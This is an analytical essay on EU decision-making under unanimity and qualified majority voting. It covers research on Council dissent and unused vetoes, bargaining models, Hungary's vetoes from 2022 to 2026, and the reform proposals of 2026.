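The 82% is an upper limit on the share of these disapproving governments that lost but did not oppose the text in the vote. The text often changed between the debate and the vote, so some of them may have got what they wanted. Ministers may also exaggerate their objections on camera. Still, the speeches seem to reflect real positions. Wratil and Hobolt compared 209 positions from filmed debates with what experts had reported in interviews and found a correlation of 0.60. For debates held within a year of the proposal on issues that mattered to the government, the correlation was 0.78.

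In a later article on the same debates, Hobolt and Wratil found that governments' positions followed public opinion at home, but mainly on issues that were prominent there. They also point out that 31 of the 89 debates have no matching vote. Eight of these were about presidency work programmes, and the other 23 were about laws with no official vote or no reported result. The finance ministers debated a proposed financial transaction tax eight times, more than any other proposal, but it never appears in the voting record.

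These results cover only finance ministers. *Glimpsing Behind Closed Doors*, by Cross, Hoerner and colleagues, has since extended the data to public debates in other fields.

### Voting against to be seen

Some governments want people at home to notice their opposition. German representatives can use a vote against to show the Länder, Germany's regional states, that they fought a measure Germany must now carry out. John Major's government in Britain readily opposed texts in public, while Tony Blair's distanced itself from the practice. Environment ministers sometimes oppose a law as too weak, knowing it will pass anyway. Novak heard of ministers who announced they had voted against laws they had supported.

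In 2014 Novak described such signalling as exceptional and typical of only a few states, chiefly Denmark, Germany and Britain. Statistical research suggests that it is more systematic. Hagemann, Bailer and Herzog (2019), in *Signals to their parliaments?*, analysed votes on 1,513 decisions from 2004 to 2014 and an index of how closely each national parliament can supervise its government on EU matters. Other things being equal, a government whose parliament was as powerful as Denmark's was more than twice as likely to vote against or abstain as one whose parliament was as weak as those of Belgium and Luxembourg. Governments were also roughly three times as likely to do so where bargaining power in parliament was spread among the most parties as where it was most concentrated, although the likelihood was low in every case.

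Hagemann and colleagues interpret these votes as signals to parliament, but Novak's interviews suggest that strong parliaments may expose disagreement that would stay hidden elsewhere, without giving ministers any new reason to disagree. In Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, members of parliament check how their minister votes, so a minister who opposed a text in private cannot quietly join the majority afterwards. Under either interpretation, a norm shared by all negotiators would not easily explain the pattern.

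Ministers can also signal disagreement without voting against. Governments attached 1,420 formal statements to their votes between May 2004 and the end of 2016, and 77% of these accompanied votes in favour. A government was more than twice as likely to add a negative statement just before a national election as at the start of its term. The timing of elections had no significant effect on the votes themselves. Governments that wanted to impress voters before an election seem to have preferred a negative statement to the more drastic step of voting against.

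Public opinion also affects how governments vote in the Council, though less widely. *Government responsiveness in the European Union* (Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil, 2017) found that governments with more Eurosceptic voters are more likely to dissent on acts that would extend the EU's powers.

Signalling and blame avoidance both assume that people at home are watching. Which one a minister chooses depends on whether those people prefer open opposition or agreement, and their preference can change. Novak thought in 2014 that the euro crisis had already made governments less reluctant to dissent openly. The recent fall in consensus is consistent with such a change, but nobody has shown that the change caused it.

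### What publishing votes has changed

Before 1993, presidencies sometimes declared a qualified majority that did not exist. In Novak's example, so many governments opposed a pay rise for EU civil servants that it could not pass, but staff were threatening to strike. The presidency announced a qualified majority anyway and asked the representatives who had instructions to vote against the rise to keep silent. Those representatives then told their capitals that the others had outvoted them. A representative could not do this today, because the published result would show that their government had voted in favour.

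Publication also means that opponents can no longer keep their names out of the minutes. But it did not make losers much more willing to dissent, since the share of contested acts was about the same in 2008 as in 1988. Dissent may even have fallen, because the 1988 minutes probably left out some opponents. A fall would fit the idea that losers stay silent mainly for fear of voters, but they were already joining the majority before 1993, when they mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment in front of their colleagues. Publication probably gave them a second reason to stay silent. An official in the secretariat told Novak that showing the votes online deterred losers from voting against. *The Silence of Ministers* (Novak 2013) argues that this kind of blame avoidance conflicts with democratic accountability.

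Opening the ministers' meetings to the public also moved some bargaining to the lunch break. Presidencies of the Environment Council learned to use the public sessions, because ministers found it harder to reject environmental protection on camera than behind closed doors. Publicity could therefore weaken a blocking minority before any vote.

Even the published results are not easy to use. According to SWP, the EU has stopped releasing them as data tables, so the institute had to write a program to collect them from the official register. A member of parliament can still check a single vote, but following a government's record over several years takes much more work.

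### What a silent vote reveals

Under qualified majority, a vote in favour is weak evidence of who influenced the law. In the example with four opponents, Hungary wins a concession while Germany, Italy and Poland get almost nothing, yet all four may vote in favour. Hungary could not have blocked the law alone, so its concession also depended on the opposition of the other three.

The number of dissenting votes does not show how often a government lost. Novak's interviewees said that France tends to accept a compromise early to avoid being outvoted, while Germany is less bothered by being in the minority. France's very low rate of dissent may therefore reflect its negotiating habits as much as its success.

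A government's silence is more informative under unanimity than under majority voting. A government that lets a text pass could have stopped it, so it must have preferred the text to the consequences of a veto. It may still have disliked the text and given way under pressure, but it cannot say that the others outvoted it.

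## Whether unused vetoes change outcomes

To test whether a veto changed a law, researchers have to compare the law with what each government wanted and with existing law. The main source is DEU (Decision-making in the European Union), a dataset on 66 Commission proposals from 1999 to 2001, when the EU had 15 members. Experts who knew the negotiations, most of them from the Council, identified the disputed issues in each proposal. They scored the two most extreme positions on each issue 0 and 100, and placed each government, the Commission and the European Parliament on that scale. They also estimated how much each of these actors cared about the issue (its salience).

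The dataset covers only proposals that caused some disagreement and that Agence Europe, a specialist news service, reported on. A veto should matter more for these proposals than for routine laws.

### Expected and actual votes against

König and Junge combined these positions with the Council's minutes for 48 of the proposals, leaving out 18 for which nobody had placed existing law on the scale. They calculated whether each government's ideal was closer to the proposed change or to existing law across all the issues in a proposal, giving more weight to those the government cared about. If governments closer to existing law had voted against, they would have cast 176 votes against out of about 720. They cast only 14.

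| Role of the European Parliament | Council's voting rule | Expected votes against | Actual votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an opinion | Qualified majority | 97 (36%) | 10 |
| Gives an opinion | Unanimity | 28 (17%) | 0 |
| Decides jointly with the Council | Qualified majority | 32 (15%) | 4 |
| Decides jointly with the Council | Unanimity | 19 (25%) | 0 |

The model predicted 76% of the votes correctly, while always guessing "in favour" would have been correct for 98%. The expert estimates still help somewhat to predict votes against. The model's error counts imply that ten of the 14 votes against came from governments predicted to oppose the proposal. Governments that preferred existing law were therefore about eight times as likely as the others to vote against, but 94% of them still voted in favour.

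Under qualified majority this is easy to explain, since governments that cannot block a law usually join the majority. The votes under unanimity are a bigger problem for the idea that proposers anticipate vetoes. In the take-it-or-leave-it model, a proposer never offers a veto holder anything worse than existing law, so no government should have preferred existing law to a proposal that needed its consent. König and Junge counted 47 cases in which a government did, about three for each of the 16 proposals under unanimity. In each case, the government let the proposal pass although it could have stopped it. The zeros in the last column add nothing to this finding, because the Council adopted all 48 proposals, and a single vote against would have prevented adoption under unanimity.

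Unanimity may still have given opponents some protection. Where Parliament only gave an opinion, 17% of governments preferred existing law under unanimity, compared with 36% under qualified majority. Where Parliament decided jointly with the Council, the share was higher under unanimity, but that comparison includes only five proposals under unanimity.

### Trading support across laws

König and Junge's own explanation is logrolling, in which governments trade support on one matter for support on another. Suppose existing law is at 20 and a government with a veto wants 40, but the new law is at 70. The new law leaves the government 30 points from its ideal instead of 20, a loss of 10 points. If its partners also agree to a second law that moves policy 15 points closer to its ideal, and it cares equally about both laws, it gains 5 points overall by accepting both.

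The veto still matters in this example, because without it the partners would not have needed to offer the second law. But a test of one law at a time would show the government accepting a bad deal. The 47 cases are therefore evidence against anticipation of vetoes within each law, but governments with a veto may have obtained something elsewhere.

König and Junge tested whether such trades were possible by drawing random combinations of up to ten proposals, either from the same policy field or from the same period. They drew 1,000 combinations of each size and calculated how many governments would prefer the whole package to existing law. Support rose quickly once a package contained a few proposals. When they replaced the real positions with random ones, larger packages did not attract more support, so governments' real interests were evidently well suited to trading. The Council's structure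 also helps, because Coreper handles files from many fields at once and ministers meet by field.

The simulation shows only that governments could have traded, and its predictions match the actual votes only loosely. It correctly predicted strong agreement on economic and financial affairs, but it predicted the least agreement on justice and home affairs, where no government voted against a proposal. That field had only two proposals, and the 14 votes against across all fields are too few to test a ranking of fields.

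Another model tested on the same data gives little evidence of explicit trades. *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), the final chapter of the book that first presented the DEU results, discusses a model in which pairs of governments exchange concessions on issues they value differently. It predicted the laws no better than a simpler model without exchanges. The predicted exchanges would also have harmed other governments about twice as much as they helped them, making consensus harder to reach. Schneider and colleagues think that favours in the Council are usually less explicit. A government gives way to one that cares more about the issue and expects the same treatment when it cares more. If so, the return favour may come years later, in a law that researchers would not connect with the first.

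### Errors in the estimates

In some of the 47 cases, the government may never have preferred existing law. König and Junge mention inaccurate positions as a simple explanation, and they had to estimate missing positions statistically. When researchers compared 35 DEU positions with estimates from other experts, 28 agreed to within 25 points, three differed by 50 points or more, and four were not comparable.

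A difference of 25 points can easily change the result of this test. In the earlier example, with existing law at 20, a government that wants 40 would barely accept a law at 60. If an expert places that government at 35, it seems to prefer existing law by ten points. The better a proposer anticipates the veto, the more governments will be close to their limit, and the more often a small error in placing them will look like a violation of the model.

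The scale can also miss what a government obtained. On environmental laws between 2004 and 2009, most requests from individual governments, such as for exemptions, lower standards or more time, ended up at least partly in the law. An exemption may be worth a lot to one state without changing the law for the others.

Another problem is that existing law does not always continue if negotiations fail. In 1997 governments negotiated the Stability and Growth Pact, the rules on budget deficits for countries that adopt the euro. A government that liked the existing rules could not keep them by blocking the pact, because failure would probably have kept some countries out of the euro. So it could reasonably prefer the old rules to the pact but still prefer the pact to failure.

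### The compromise model

The DEU researchers used their dataset to test competing models of how the EU decides. Procedural models start from the treaties and calculate what a proposer could get past each government or institution that could block it. Bargaining models assume that the participants agree informally beforehand. Schneider and colleagues report that bargaining models predicted the laws best and procedural models worst. Models that combined the two did worse the more procedure they included.

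The most accurate was the compromise model, which is just a weighted average of what everyone wants:

outcome = Σ(power × salience × position) / Σ(power × salience)

Suppose four governments with equal power must agree unanimously. One wants 30 and cares twice as much about the issue as each of the other three, which all want 80. The compromise model predicts (2 × 30 + 3 × 80) / 5, or 60. If existing law is at 20, the take-it-or-leave-it model predicts 40, which is 20 points lower, because the first government would reject anything higher.

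The formula does not include existing law, so moving existing law from 20 to 10 would raise the veto holder's limit from 40 to 50 but leave the compromise at 60. The compromise is also much further from the first government's ideal than existing law was. The model therefore predicts that governments will let through laws they like less than existing law, as seems to have happened in the 47 cases.

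Christopher Achen, a political scientist who contributed to the book, gave the formula a theoretical basis. He showed that it approximates the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains compared with failure. Let *F* be what each government loses if the talks fail, and let *v*, *s* and *x* be a government's power, salience and ideal. Its gain from an outcome *y* is *F* − *s*(*y* − *x*)². Raising each gain to the power *v*, multiplying the results and taking the logarithm gives:

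Σ *v* log(*F* − *s*(*y* − *x*)²) ≈ constant − (1/*F*) Σ *vs*(*y* − *x*)²

The approximation holds when *F* is large. The best outcome is then the one with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances, which is the weighted average.

The Nash solution requires everyone to agree, so each government has influence because the others need its consent. Existing law drops out of the derivation because failing to agree is so bad for every government that small differences in how much each likes existing law no longer matter. The success of the compromise model is therefore evidence that governments seldom see existing law as an attractive alternative, but it doesn't show that they ignore one another's power to block.

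Schneider and colleagues offer a more social explanation. They argue that officials think unanimity is the right way to decide even when a majority would be enough, and that governments which meet constantly avoid exploiting a strong position. The performance of a model based on threats and challenges between governments, which did only slightly better than the procedural models, supports this explanation.

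*Resolving Controversy in the European Union* (Thomson 2011) extended the research to more than 300 disputed issues, including some from after the 2004 enlargement. Models that left out the reversion point again made the smallest errors. The same pattern held in disputes over the euro area's budget rules between 1997 and 2013. The compromise model missed the outcome by 18 points on average, compared with 31 for a procedural model that used existing law on each issue as the reversion point, and 20 for the same model when failure was assumed to be very damaging.

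### Whether the comparison is fair to veto models

Errors in the data hurt procedural models more than the compromise model. In the example with four governments, suppose an expert places the first government at 40 instead of 30. Its limit rises from 40 to 60, so the veto model's prediction moves by 20 points. The compromise model's prediction moves only from 60 to 64, because it averages several positions and only one of them is wrong.

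Slapin (2014), in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, argued that once researchers allow for such errors, the DEU data cannot distinguish between most of the models. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, replied that this conclusion depends on unrealistic assumptions. They found that if the Council worked as the procedural model describes, that model would have made the most accurate predictions even with large errors in the data. Measurement error alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the veto models predicted so badly.

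The selection of cases is a more serious limitation. Schneider and colleagues point out that the comparison covers only proposals on which the EU reached a decision, so it leaves out those that the Commission withdrew or governments postponed indefinitely. A government that prefers existing law to every alternative would have its greatest success among these omitted proposals. The DEU results are therefore good evidence about the content of laws that pass, but provide little evidence about how many proposals never pass.

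Even for adopted laws, a model can predict outcomes well without explaining them. A simple average of positions that ignored power and salience often predicted outcomes better than models with a firmer basis in theory, but either fear of a veto or a norm of fairness could produce a result near that average.

### Vetoes among heads of government

The strongest statements that vetoes matter come from people who have faced them. *Bargaining Power in the European Council* (Tallberg, 2007) draws on interviews with 33 people, including 13 current or former heads of government or foreign ministers, about summits since the early 1990s. The interviewees described vetoes in the European Council, which normally decides by unanimity, as rare but very effective.

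They gave several reasons why leaders seldom use their vetoes. A skilled negotiator can show the others how important an issue is without blocking anything. Leaders lose credibility if they veto something minor or use the veto often. David O'Sullivan, a former secretary general of the Commission, compared the veto to a card that each leader can play only once, even if they would like to block three proposals. Tarja Halonen, then president of Finland, said a leader also needs a plan for what comes next, because a veto only interrupts the talks. Göran Persson, a former Swedish prime minister, thought a veto was an asset only as long as its holder did not use it.

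Tallberg also describes how leaders can make an objection count without a public veto. In the weeks before a summit, the head of government holding the presidency meets each of the others alone. More private meetings, known as confessionals, take place during the summit. Leaders use these meetings to say what they could not accept, and the presidency looks for a compromise within those limits. This closely resembles anticipation in the models, except that the presidency can ask where the limits are instead of guessing.

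The interviewees still considered the veto less important than a country's size. One prime minister joked that Luxembourg could veto something once a decade and Britain once a week. In the terms of the earlier model, using a veto hurts a small state more, so others can ask it for larger concessions. Some also thought that enlargement had made blocking harder, because holding out against 24 partners takes more nerve than holding out against five.

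Participants believed that vetoes most influenced the EU's long-term budget and treaty reform, where leaders can plausibly claim a vital interest. Several mentioned Spain's success in obtaining regional funds. Others credited Felipe González, the former Spanish prime minister, with very good deals, but he stressed how rare vetoes were. This difference shows why interviews are weak evidence. They record what leaders think influenced the others, and several people can be wrong about the same negotiation.

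### Evidence from the Amsterdam Treaty

Treaty negotiations can be used to check those impressions, because every member state has to agree and failure leaves the old treaty in force. In *Veto Power*, Slapin (2011) analysed 228 proposed changes that governments discussed before signing the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997. For each change, he compared the 15 governments' positions with the final treaty. He wanted to know whether the result depended on how many governments preferred the existing rules or on how large their countries were.

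A proposed change had less than an even chance of entering the treaty once five or more governments preferred the existing rules. Changes to the EU's institutions became almost impossible with six opponents, while changes to justice and home affairs often passed with as many as nine. Slapin found no reliable additional effect of a country's size after accounting for the number of opponents, whether he measured size by economic output, population or votes in the Council. Joint support from Germany, France and Britain did not help a proposal either.

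One of his calculations concerns a plan to count both states and population when the Council votes. If Germany had switched from supporting the plan to opposing it, the plan's chance of success would have fallen from 28.8% to 24.2%, or by 4.6 percentage points. Assuming Denmark had supported the plan, the same switch by Denmark would have lowered the chance by 5.4 points. In some other versions of the calculation, Germany's switch had a larger effect than Denmark's, up to 14 points compared with six, but the difference was not statistically significant. A country's size may therefore have had an effect that 228 issues were too few to detect.

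Sweden, which was sceptical of further integration, had the most influence in Slapin's analysis. When seven governments supported a change, it was about 20 percentage points more likely to succeed if Sweden was among them. But Britain, which also wanted few changes, had almost no measurable influence, so being content with the existing rules did not always make a government influential.

These results fit a veto over the whole treaty better than a separate veto over each item. Many changes survived the opposition of several governments, whereas a single opponent could have blocked any change if governments could veto individual items. A government could reject the whole treaty, but it then lost the parts it wanted. The threat to do so presumably became more believable as more governments objected to the same item. However, an informal norm against overriding large groups would produce a similar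 pattern, and Slapin mainly compared the veto explanation with theories based on size.

His historical chapter is better evidence that the rule itself mattered. Large states wanted to change the voting weights and reduce the number of European commissioners, while small states wanted to keep both as they were. The small states mostly prevailed in the negotiations for the Amsterdam and Nice treaties. Governments made progress only after a convention working under different rules had drafted a new text. The issues and the main opponents were still much the same, although governments also had to approve the resulting treaty unanimously.

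Slapin treated the changes as separate decisions, which ignores trades between them. He argues that this makes the result more convincing. If supporters of change had regularly won over opponents by conceding on other changes, the number of opponents would have had little connection with the outcome. The connection was strong, so trading cannot have cancelled out the effect of opposition.

Slapin also argues that a government can safely block its partners only if they cannot credibly threaten to exclude it. In his mathematical model, a state that values its membership gives way if the others can throw it out. He traces this in Britain's relations with the European Community after it joined in 1973. As British trade with the other members grew, leaving became more costly, so Britain's threats to leave became less believable. Its threats to block progress became more effective over the same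 period, because the others expected it to remain a member.

### Veto threats and national scrutiny

On everyday laws, ministers may sometimes vote against a text because their threat to oppose it failed to win concessions. Finke (2017), in *Underneath the culture of consensus*, assumes that ministers make such threats during the negotiations. If the others do not meet their demands, they must vote against the text, or nobody will believe their next threat. On this account, a vote against protects the minister's reputation in the Council, while research on signalling treats it as a message to people at home.

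Finke identified conditions in national politics under which a minister could make a credible threat for strategic reasons, then examined whether they helped to explain open disagreement. They had a strong effect on disagreement over laws that the national parliament was not scrutinising, but no effect when it was scrutinising them. One plausible reason is that scrutiny reveals what a government really wants. A minister can exaggerate an objection in private talks, but not so easily when other governments can follow the debate in that minister's parliament.

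The result makes it more likely that ministers threaten one another behind closed doors. It is weaker evidence that the threats work, because Finke explains how ministers voted, not how much the law changed. A successful threat would lead to a concession and a vote in favour, so it would not appear among the disagreements he studied.

### Which governments get their way

If a formal veto gave every state equal influence, laws should reflect what small and large states want about equally, whereas if size mattered more, laws should be closer to what large states want. Golub's *How the European Union does not work* (2012) tested both expectations for everyday EU laws, again with positions from 1999 to 2001. It measured how close each law came to what a government wanted, giving more weight to the issues that government cared about. The evidence supported neither expectation. Smaller states did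 better than larger ones, with the United Kingdom as the exception, according to the University of Reading's summary, *UK leads the larger states when it comes to EU success* (2012).

Small states did better partly because they concentrated on fewer proposals and avoided extreme positions, but France and Germany still did considerably worse than the others after Golub controlled for both. The ranking is hard to attribute to vetoes because many of these laws needed only a qualified majority, under which a small state has the least power to block.

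Häge warns that small states may also look successful because of luck, since one whose position happens to be close to a large state's will end up near the compromise without having influenced anyone. To separate influence from luck, his study of the air quality directive followed individual demands instead of comparing each government's opening position with the result. He used the Council's internal documents to record which governments supported each demand at each stage.

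The number of supporters was an important predictor of whether a demand entered the text, both in the working party and at higher levels, even though working parties never vote. This is consistent with governments looking for blocking minorities, since a demand with many supporters is then risky to ignore. But officials may also see a widely shared demand as more reasonable, and the two explanations are difficult to separate in a single directive.

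Häge's result also helps to reconcile Golub's ranking with Tallberg's interviews. Leaders told Tallberg that large states set the terms of negotiations, and large states did make more demands on air quality. They could dominate the discussion and still get a smaller share of what they asked for. Tallberg and Golub also studied different institutions. Heads of government deal with a few exceptional disputes, while Golub's laws came mostly from ordinary negotiations among ministers and officials.

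### Where a veto has the most influence

The evidence that unused vetoes change outcomes is strongest for treaty reform. If the talks fail, the old treaty continues to apply, so a government that is content with it can wait. The stakes are also high enough to justify annoying the other governments. At Amsterdam, governments dropped many proposed changes without anyone vetoing the treaty, as we would expect if they took opponents' objections into account in advance. The evidence for the long-term budget, which also requires unanimity, relies more on participants' own accounts.

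On ordinary laws, a legal veto seems to protect its holder much less than the simple model implies. Even if half of the 47 cases were errors, more than 20 would remain in which a government could have stopped a proposal it liked less than existing law but let it through. Governments deal with many such proposals every year, and may value their partners' goodwill more than winning on any one of them. Under qualified majority voting, influence appears to depend on the size of the opposing group, and a government without allies has little leverage.

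This difference suggests that, even under unanimity, an unused veto is powerful only if its holder can accept a failure to agree and the other governments believe it cares enough about the issue to accept the political consequences of blocking. None of the statistical tests covers individual decisions on sanctions or other foreign policy, which also require unanimity and which some governments have been much more willing to block.

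## What happens when vetoes are used often

Foreign policy, sanctions and the admission of new members still require unanimity. Between 2022 and 2026, Hungary under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán repeatedly used that rule to block or delay aid to Ukraine, sanctions on Russia and decisions on the EU budget. In *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*, Kiorri quotes Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank. Nguyen thinks governments now use vetoes as "political leverage for unrelated goals", such as getting EU money released or appealing to voters at home. Patrick Müller, a professor of European studies in Vienna, adds that Hungary tried to hide such links, which makes them hard to prove.

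### Hungary's vetoes and what they obtained

One early dispute was about the proposal itself, with no hidden link to another issue. In May 2022 the Commission proposed an embargo on Russian oil. Hungary objected because it has no coast and got most of its oil from Russia through the Druzhba pipeline. After almost four weeks, EU leaders exempted pipeline oil, and the rest of the embargo went ahead.

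The disputes of December 2022 were different because the EU was withholding money from Hungary over concerns about corruption and the courts. The Commission had proposed freezing about €7.5 billion, and Hungary stood to lose most of a separate €5.8 billion in recovery grants unless the Council approved its spending plan by the end of the year. Hungary was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and, since June, a 15% minimum tax on large companies. On 12 December the ambassadors settled all four matters together. Hungary dropped both vetoes, and the other governments approved its plan and reduced the freeze to about €6.3 billion. The vetoes may have won Hungary the €1.2 billion reduction and the timely approval of its plan. But Hungary had also passed some of the reforms the EU wanted, and it still had to meet more conditions before it could collect the grants.

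A year later Orbán opposed opening membership talks with Ukraine. The day before the leaders met, the Commission gave Hungary access to about €10.2 billion of frozen funds. It said Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence, but the European Parliament later challenged the decision in court. At the summit Orbán left the room at the suggestion of the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and the other 26 leaders agreed to open the talks. That same night he vetoed €50 billion in aid to Ukraine. He wanted a new vote on the aid every year, which would have let him veto it each time. Seven weeks later he accepted an annual debate instead.

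Orbán's absence from the room allowed only the first step. Each later stage of the talks also needed Hungary's consent, and no group of negotiating chapters opened for two years. In June 2026, after Orbán had lost office, the leaders noted a "new impetus" in the enlargement process, according to the news site The New Union Post (2026). Two groups of chapters still could not open until October.

The last dispute concerned a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, which EU leaders agreed on in December 2025. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic agreed to let the others go ahead in return for not having to contribute. The EU's long-term budget was to guarantee the borrowing, which required a unanimous change to the budget's rules. In February 2026 Hungary refused to approve the change until oil flowed again through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine and had stopped working in January. Nguyen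 believes this was the first time a government had vetoed something after agreeing not to. The deadlock continued as of 19 March.

### Ways round a veto

The gentlest ways around a veto depend on the objecting government's cooperation. A decision that requires unanimity fails only if someone votes against it, so a leader who leaves the room lets it pass without endorsing it. In foreign policy, a government can also use "constructive abstention", which means it does not have to apply the decision but accepts that the EU is bound by it. Kiorri counts two uses: by Cyprus in 2008, when the EU launched a mission in Kosovo, and by Ireland, Austria and Malta in 2022, over lethal aid to Ukraine.

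**Another legal basis.** The majority can sometimes reach the same result under a treaty article that does not require unanimity. All the governments had to agree every six months to renew the EU's freeze on about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets, so Hungary alone could have ended it. In December 2025 the Council extended the freeze indefinitely under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a qualified majority to act in severe economic difficulties. Hungary and Slovakia voted against. The following month ministers passed a ban on Russian gas as a trade and energy law, again by qualified majority. Imposing the ban through sanctions would have needed unanimity.

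Lawyers disagree sharply about Article 122. It does not define how serious an emergency has to be, so critics fear that governments will abuse it. No court had annulled a decision based on Article 122 when Kiorri wrote, but legal challenges were increasing.

When a state objects, nine or more others can adopt a measure among themselves under "enhanced cooperation". In Agence Europe's *Maroš Šefčovič advocates acting without changing European treaties*, Commissioner Šefčovič cites the €90 billion loan as an example. The loan also shows the limits of the method, since one step still required unanimity and gave Hungary a veto again. Nguyen also points out that the European Council has begun to issue separate conclusions on Ukraine in the name of 26 members, which makes the EU look divided.

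The other governments can try to suspend the objector's vote, which Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows for serious breaches of the EU's values. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in 2018, but it stalled. All the other governments must first agree that there is a serious and persistent breach, so one ally is enough to protect the accused state. According to Nguyen, there has always been more than one state at risk of losing its vote this way.

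A "passerelle" clause lets the European Council move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority without amending the treaties. The general clause covers most policies except defence, and another covers foreign policy without military implications. Both need unanimous approval. The general clause also needs the European Parliament's consent, and any national parliament can block its use. Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission nevertheless saw it as a way to soften unanimity. No one has used either clause since they took effect in 2009, which Nguyen attributes to the requirement for unanimous approval.

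### The Mercosur vote

Where the treaties already allow a majority vote, governments don't need these devices. In January 2026 a majority approved the Mercosur trade agreement, although France and four other states voted against it and Belgium abstained. Those six states have about 31% of the EU's population, roughly four points too few to block the agreement.

Italy could have supplied the missing votes. In December its government asked for more time, and the Commission postponed the signing. In early January the Commission offered farmers earlier access to about €45 billion from the next long-term budget, and Italy then voted in favour. France had opposed the agreement for longer and more loudly, but it was Italy's vote that could still change the result.

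Hungary and France both opposed the Mercosur agreement in the January vote but could not stop it. A few weeks later, Hungary alone stopped a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. The voting rule accounts for much of that difference, since Hungary was no more determined in February than France had been in January.

The Commission got round a possible veto by splitting off the trade part, because only the rest of the agreement needs every government's approval. The vote did not end the dispute, and later in January the European Parliament voted narrowly to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement complied with the treaties.

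### The reform proposals of 2026

On 1 September 2026, Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* reported on a letter to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, from Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. The signatories promised to keep seeking consensus but warned that without common action "we will have legitimacy but no strength". Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* reported that they asked for more constructive abstention, an end to linking foreign policy with unrelated disputes, and a study of the passerelle clauses. Romania was the only signatory that had joined the EU since 2004. Italy and Poland did not sign.

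The Commission went further on 6 October. Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union* (2026) summarises its plan to use passerelle clauses for sanctions, other foreign policy, human rights and measures against tax fraud. Ministers would also decide some intermediate steps in membership talks by qualified majority, but finally admitting a new member would still need unanimity. To reassure governments, the Commission referred to an emergency brake and the Ioannina mechanism, which governments have hardly ever used under majority voting.

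The European Commission's main argument is that a larger EU will find unanimity harder, and it warned in May that one state or a very few would be able to block more decisions. For example, if each government independently had a 2% chance of blocking a decision, the decision would pass 58% of the time with 27 members and 49% with 35. But governments do not block at random. If one government is responsible for most vetoes, enlargement matters mainly because another such government might join or come to power. European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026) relays a Politico report that France, Germany and the Netherlands were among those with this worry.

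Membership talks are the easiest place to start. BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?*, by Nikolaos Tzifakis, points out that the treaties require no unanimity at the intermediate stages. The requirement comes from the "negotiating frameworks" that governments adopt for each candidate. In practice it has spread even further, to technical steps that the frameworks never envisaged, as IEP Berlin's *A Europe that acts* (2026) complains. Tzifakis proposes a different rule for each kind of decision:

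| Subject of the talks | Proposed rule | What it would take to block |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law, foreign policy, bilateral disputes | 72% of states with 65% of the population | Eight states, states with over 35% of the population, or one state using an emergency brake |
| Farm payments, regional funds, budget | The same majority | Eight states, or states with over 35% of the population |
| Single market, competitiveness, environment | The Commission's recommendation stands unless the Council rejects it within 90 days | A qualified majority against it, normally 15 states with 65% of the population |

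Under the emergency brake, a state would have to give "vital and stated reasons of national policy", and the European Council would then decide by consensus, so states would keep a veto on the most sensitive subjects. But a government that wanted something unrelated would have to justify its objection publicly or privately to the other states. It would find it difficult, for example, to present a dispute over frozen funds as a vital objection to a candidate country's courts, though it could still invent a more plausible reason. The plan also needs a unanimous decision before it can begin.

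Other ideas would restrict only new members. The Commission wants future accession treaties to include a 15-year safeguard under which a state that seriously breached EU values could lose its Council vote. Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, objects that this resembles Article 7 with a broader scope and much lower thresholds, and that it violates the equality of member states. But the safeguard is politically easier than a passerelle, because a candidate that refuses the terms stays outside the EU, whereas a current member that refuses to give up its veto keeps it.

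The Commission's plan is not binding, and diplomats told Euronews that governments were unlikely to agree to it. On 15 October the leaders adopted conclusions on enlargement and reform. DTT-NET's *EU leaders task officials with shaping enlargement ‘proposals’* (2026) reported that they asked for the plan to be reviewed in their capitals, but The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no sign of a change in approach. The New Union Post's *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (2026) reported that by the end of the month member states had begun to discuss the safeguards for new members, chiefly because Montenegro's talks were well advanced. Neither the letter nor the Commission's plan had changed a voting rule.

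### The case for keeping the veto

Linn Selle argues in *The Art of the Package Deal* (Internationale Politik Quarterly, 2026) that most governments are content with unanimity. They admit that it often makes the EU dysfunctional, but they like knowing that a veto protects their sovereignty as a last resort. Even a government annoyed by a partner's veto may need to use its own later.

CER's *Does EU enlargement require voting reform?* reports that many smaller states also expect to lose influence under majority voting. The arithmetic supports them on any single decision, because even Malta can block it alone under unanimity, while its vote seldom changes the outcome under qualified majority. But small states do not all agree, since Luxembourg, Denmark, Finland and Austria signed the September letter.

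Selle, borrowing from the political writer Manuel Müller, replies that large states can still look after themselves if the EU cannot act, while small ones depend on common action. Majority voting also makes it less likely that a few large governments will settle matters outside the EU's institutions. Golub's finding that small states did fairly well on everyday laws, many of which needed only a qualified majority, partly supports this argument. But those laws seldom concerned war or national security, where a government may care more about avoiding one disastrous defeat than about its average success.

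Marieke Ehlers, a Dutch member of the European Parliament from the Party for Freedom, makes a broader objection in The European Conservative's *Pro-Ukraine Member States Explore Ways To Admit New Countries*. She argues that national differences do not disappear when the voting rule changes, and that "Portugal will never see Ukraine the same way Poland does". She is right that a vote only decides whose view prevails. Outvoted governments may refuse to carry out a decision that needs their action, as several did over the relocation of asylum seekers. The objection is weaker for sanctions on a foreign bank or the opening of a negotiating chapter, which require less action from outvoted governments.

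### Whether frequent use strengthens a threat

When a government uses its veto repeatedly, its next threat can become more credible. Its partners learn that it does not mind annoying them, or that it gains votes at home by doing so. In the earlier model, a government that loses less by using its veto is less willing to accept a bad proposal, so the others have to offer it more. Patrick Müller also warns that each concession gives governments a reason to block another decision until they get what they want.

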